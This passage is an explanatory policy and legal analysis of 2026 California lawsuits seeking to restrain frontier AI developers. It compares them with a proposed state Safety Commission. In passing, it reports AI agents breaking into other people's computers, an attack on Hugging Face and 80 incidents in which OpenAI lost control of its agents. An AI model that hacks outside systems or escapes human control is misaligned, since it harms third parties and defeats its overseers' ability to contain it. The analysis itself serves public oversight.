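Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop the leading developers from building more powerful AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, which includes the former xAI. Public Citizen had earlier asked California and Delaware to investigate OpenAI, but in this suit the plaintiffs treat OpenAI as one of several dangerous companies rather than as a charity that broke its promises.

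Like Bonta, the nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing AI as capable as humans and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and barring AI systems from directing research into them (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

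The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the companies' own executives. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as imaginary, but they are less useful for proving that a particular company is breaking the law now, because they concern future risks.

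The nonprofits must also show that they have a right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors act on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. Bonta does not have to show a loss of money or property, so his narrower case has a better chance of reaching a decision on what the companies did.

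Even if the nonprofits pass that test, a judge may hesitate to grant such a broad order. The companies can argue that the Legislature already chose, in SB 53, to regulate advanced AI by requiring disclosure instead of banning development. The nonprofits can answer that SB 53 does not permit a company's agents to break into other people's computers. That answer supports an order against unsafe testing more than it supports a ban on all more capable models.

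The companies did not immediately comment when the nonprofits sued, and Bot Mutiny reported the next day that none had responded in court. Neither lawsuit appears to have led to a ruling by early December 2026.

### Court orders compared with Oldham's commission

Oldham's Safety Commission measure could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since voters could not have approved it before November 2026. But the attack is a useful test of how his system would have worked alongside the lawsuits:

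| | Safety Commission measure | Attorney General's lawsuit | Nonprofits' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large developers with substantial research in California | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Who decides | Seven appointed commissioners, with appeals to a court | A judge | A judge |
| When the state or court can act | Before a capability expansion, or in an emergency | After a lawsuit over alleged violations | After a lawsuit over alleged violations |
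| Possible limit on development | A delay of up to 180 days, or an emergency order of up to 74 | Orders to end unlawful practices and the nuisance | A ban on more capable systems |
| Money at stake | Up to 20 percent of California revenue during a violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, plus restitution and profits | None sought as damages |

The commission's main advantage would have been advance notice of certain changes, including the removal or weakening of existing safety measures. Bonta says OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with its models. If he is right, OpenAI might have had to describe those experiments to the commission 14 or 45 days before starting them. It could have avoided this by concluding in good faith that the experiments did not materially increase the risk, but that would have been hard to justify for models with advanced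 hacking abilities.

The commission could also have acted faster after the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and Bonta sued 118 days later. If the commission had found that a loss of human control was imminent, it could have issued an emergency order immediately. Even if extended to the full 74 days, that order would have expired well before Bonta sued.

The commission would also have already had OpenAI's registration and yearly Protection Plan, whereas Bonta had to start an investigation, issue a subpoena on September 30 and then argue about the answers. But with no deadline for reporting incidents, the commission, like Bonta, might have had to press OpenAI for details of the 80 losses of control.

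A court is better placed than Oldham's commission would have been to act when the whole industry is careless. The commission could have delayed only a company that lagged behind a certified competitor, so OpenAI would have had a strong defense against a delay order if every lab had the same trouble containing its agents, as Pusateri suggests. That defense is much weaker in court, because a judge can find a practice deceptive or dangerous even if every competitor does it.
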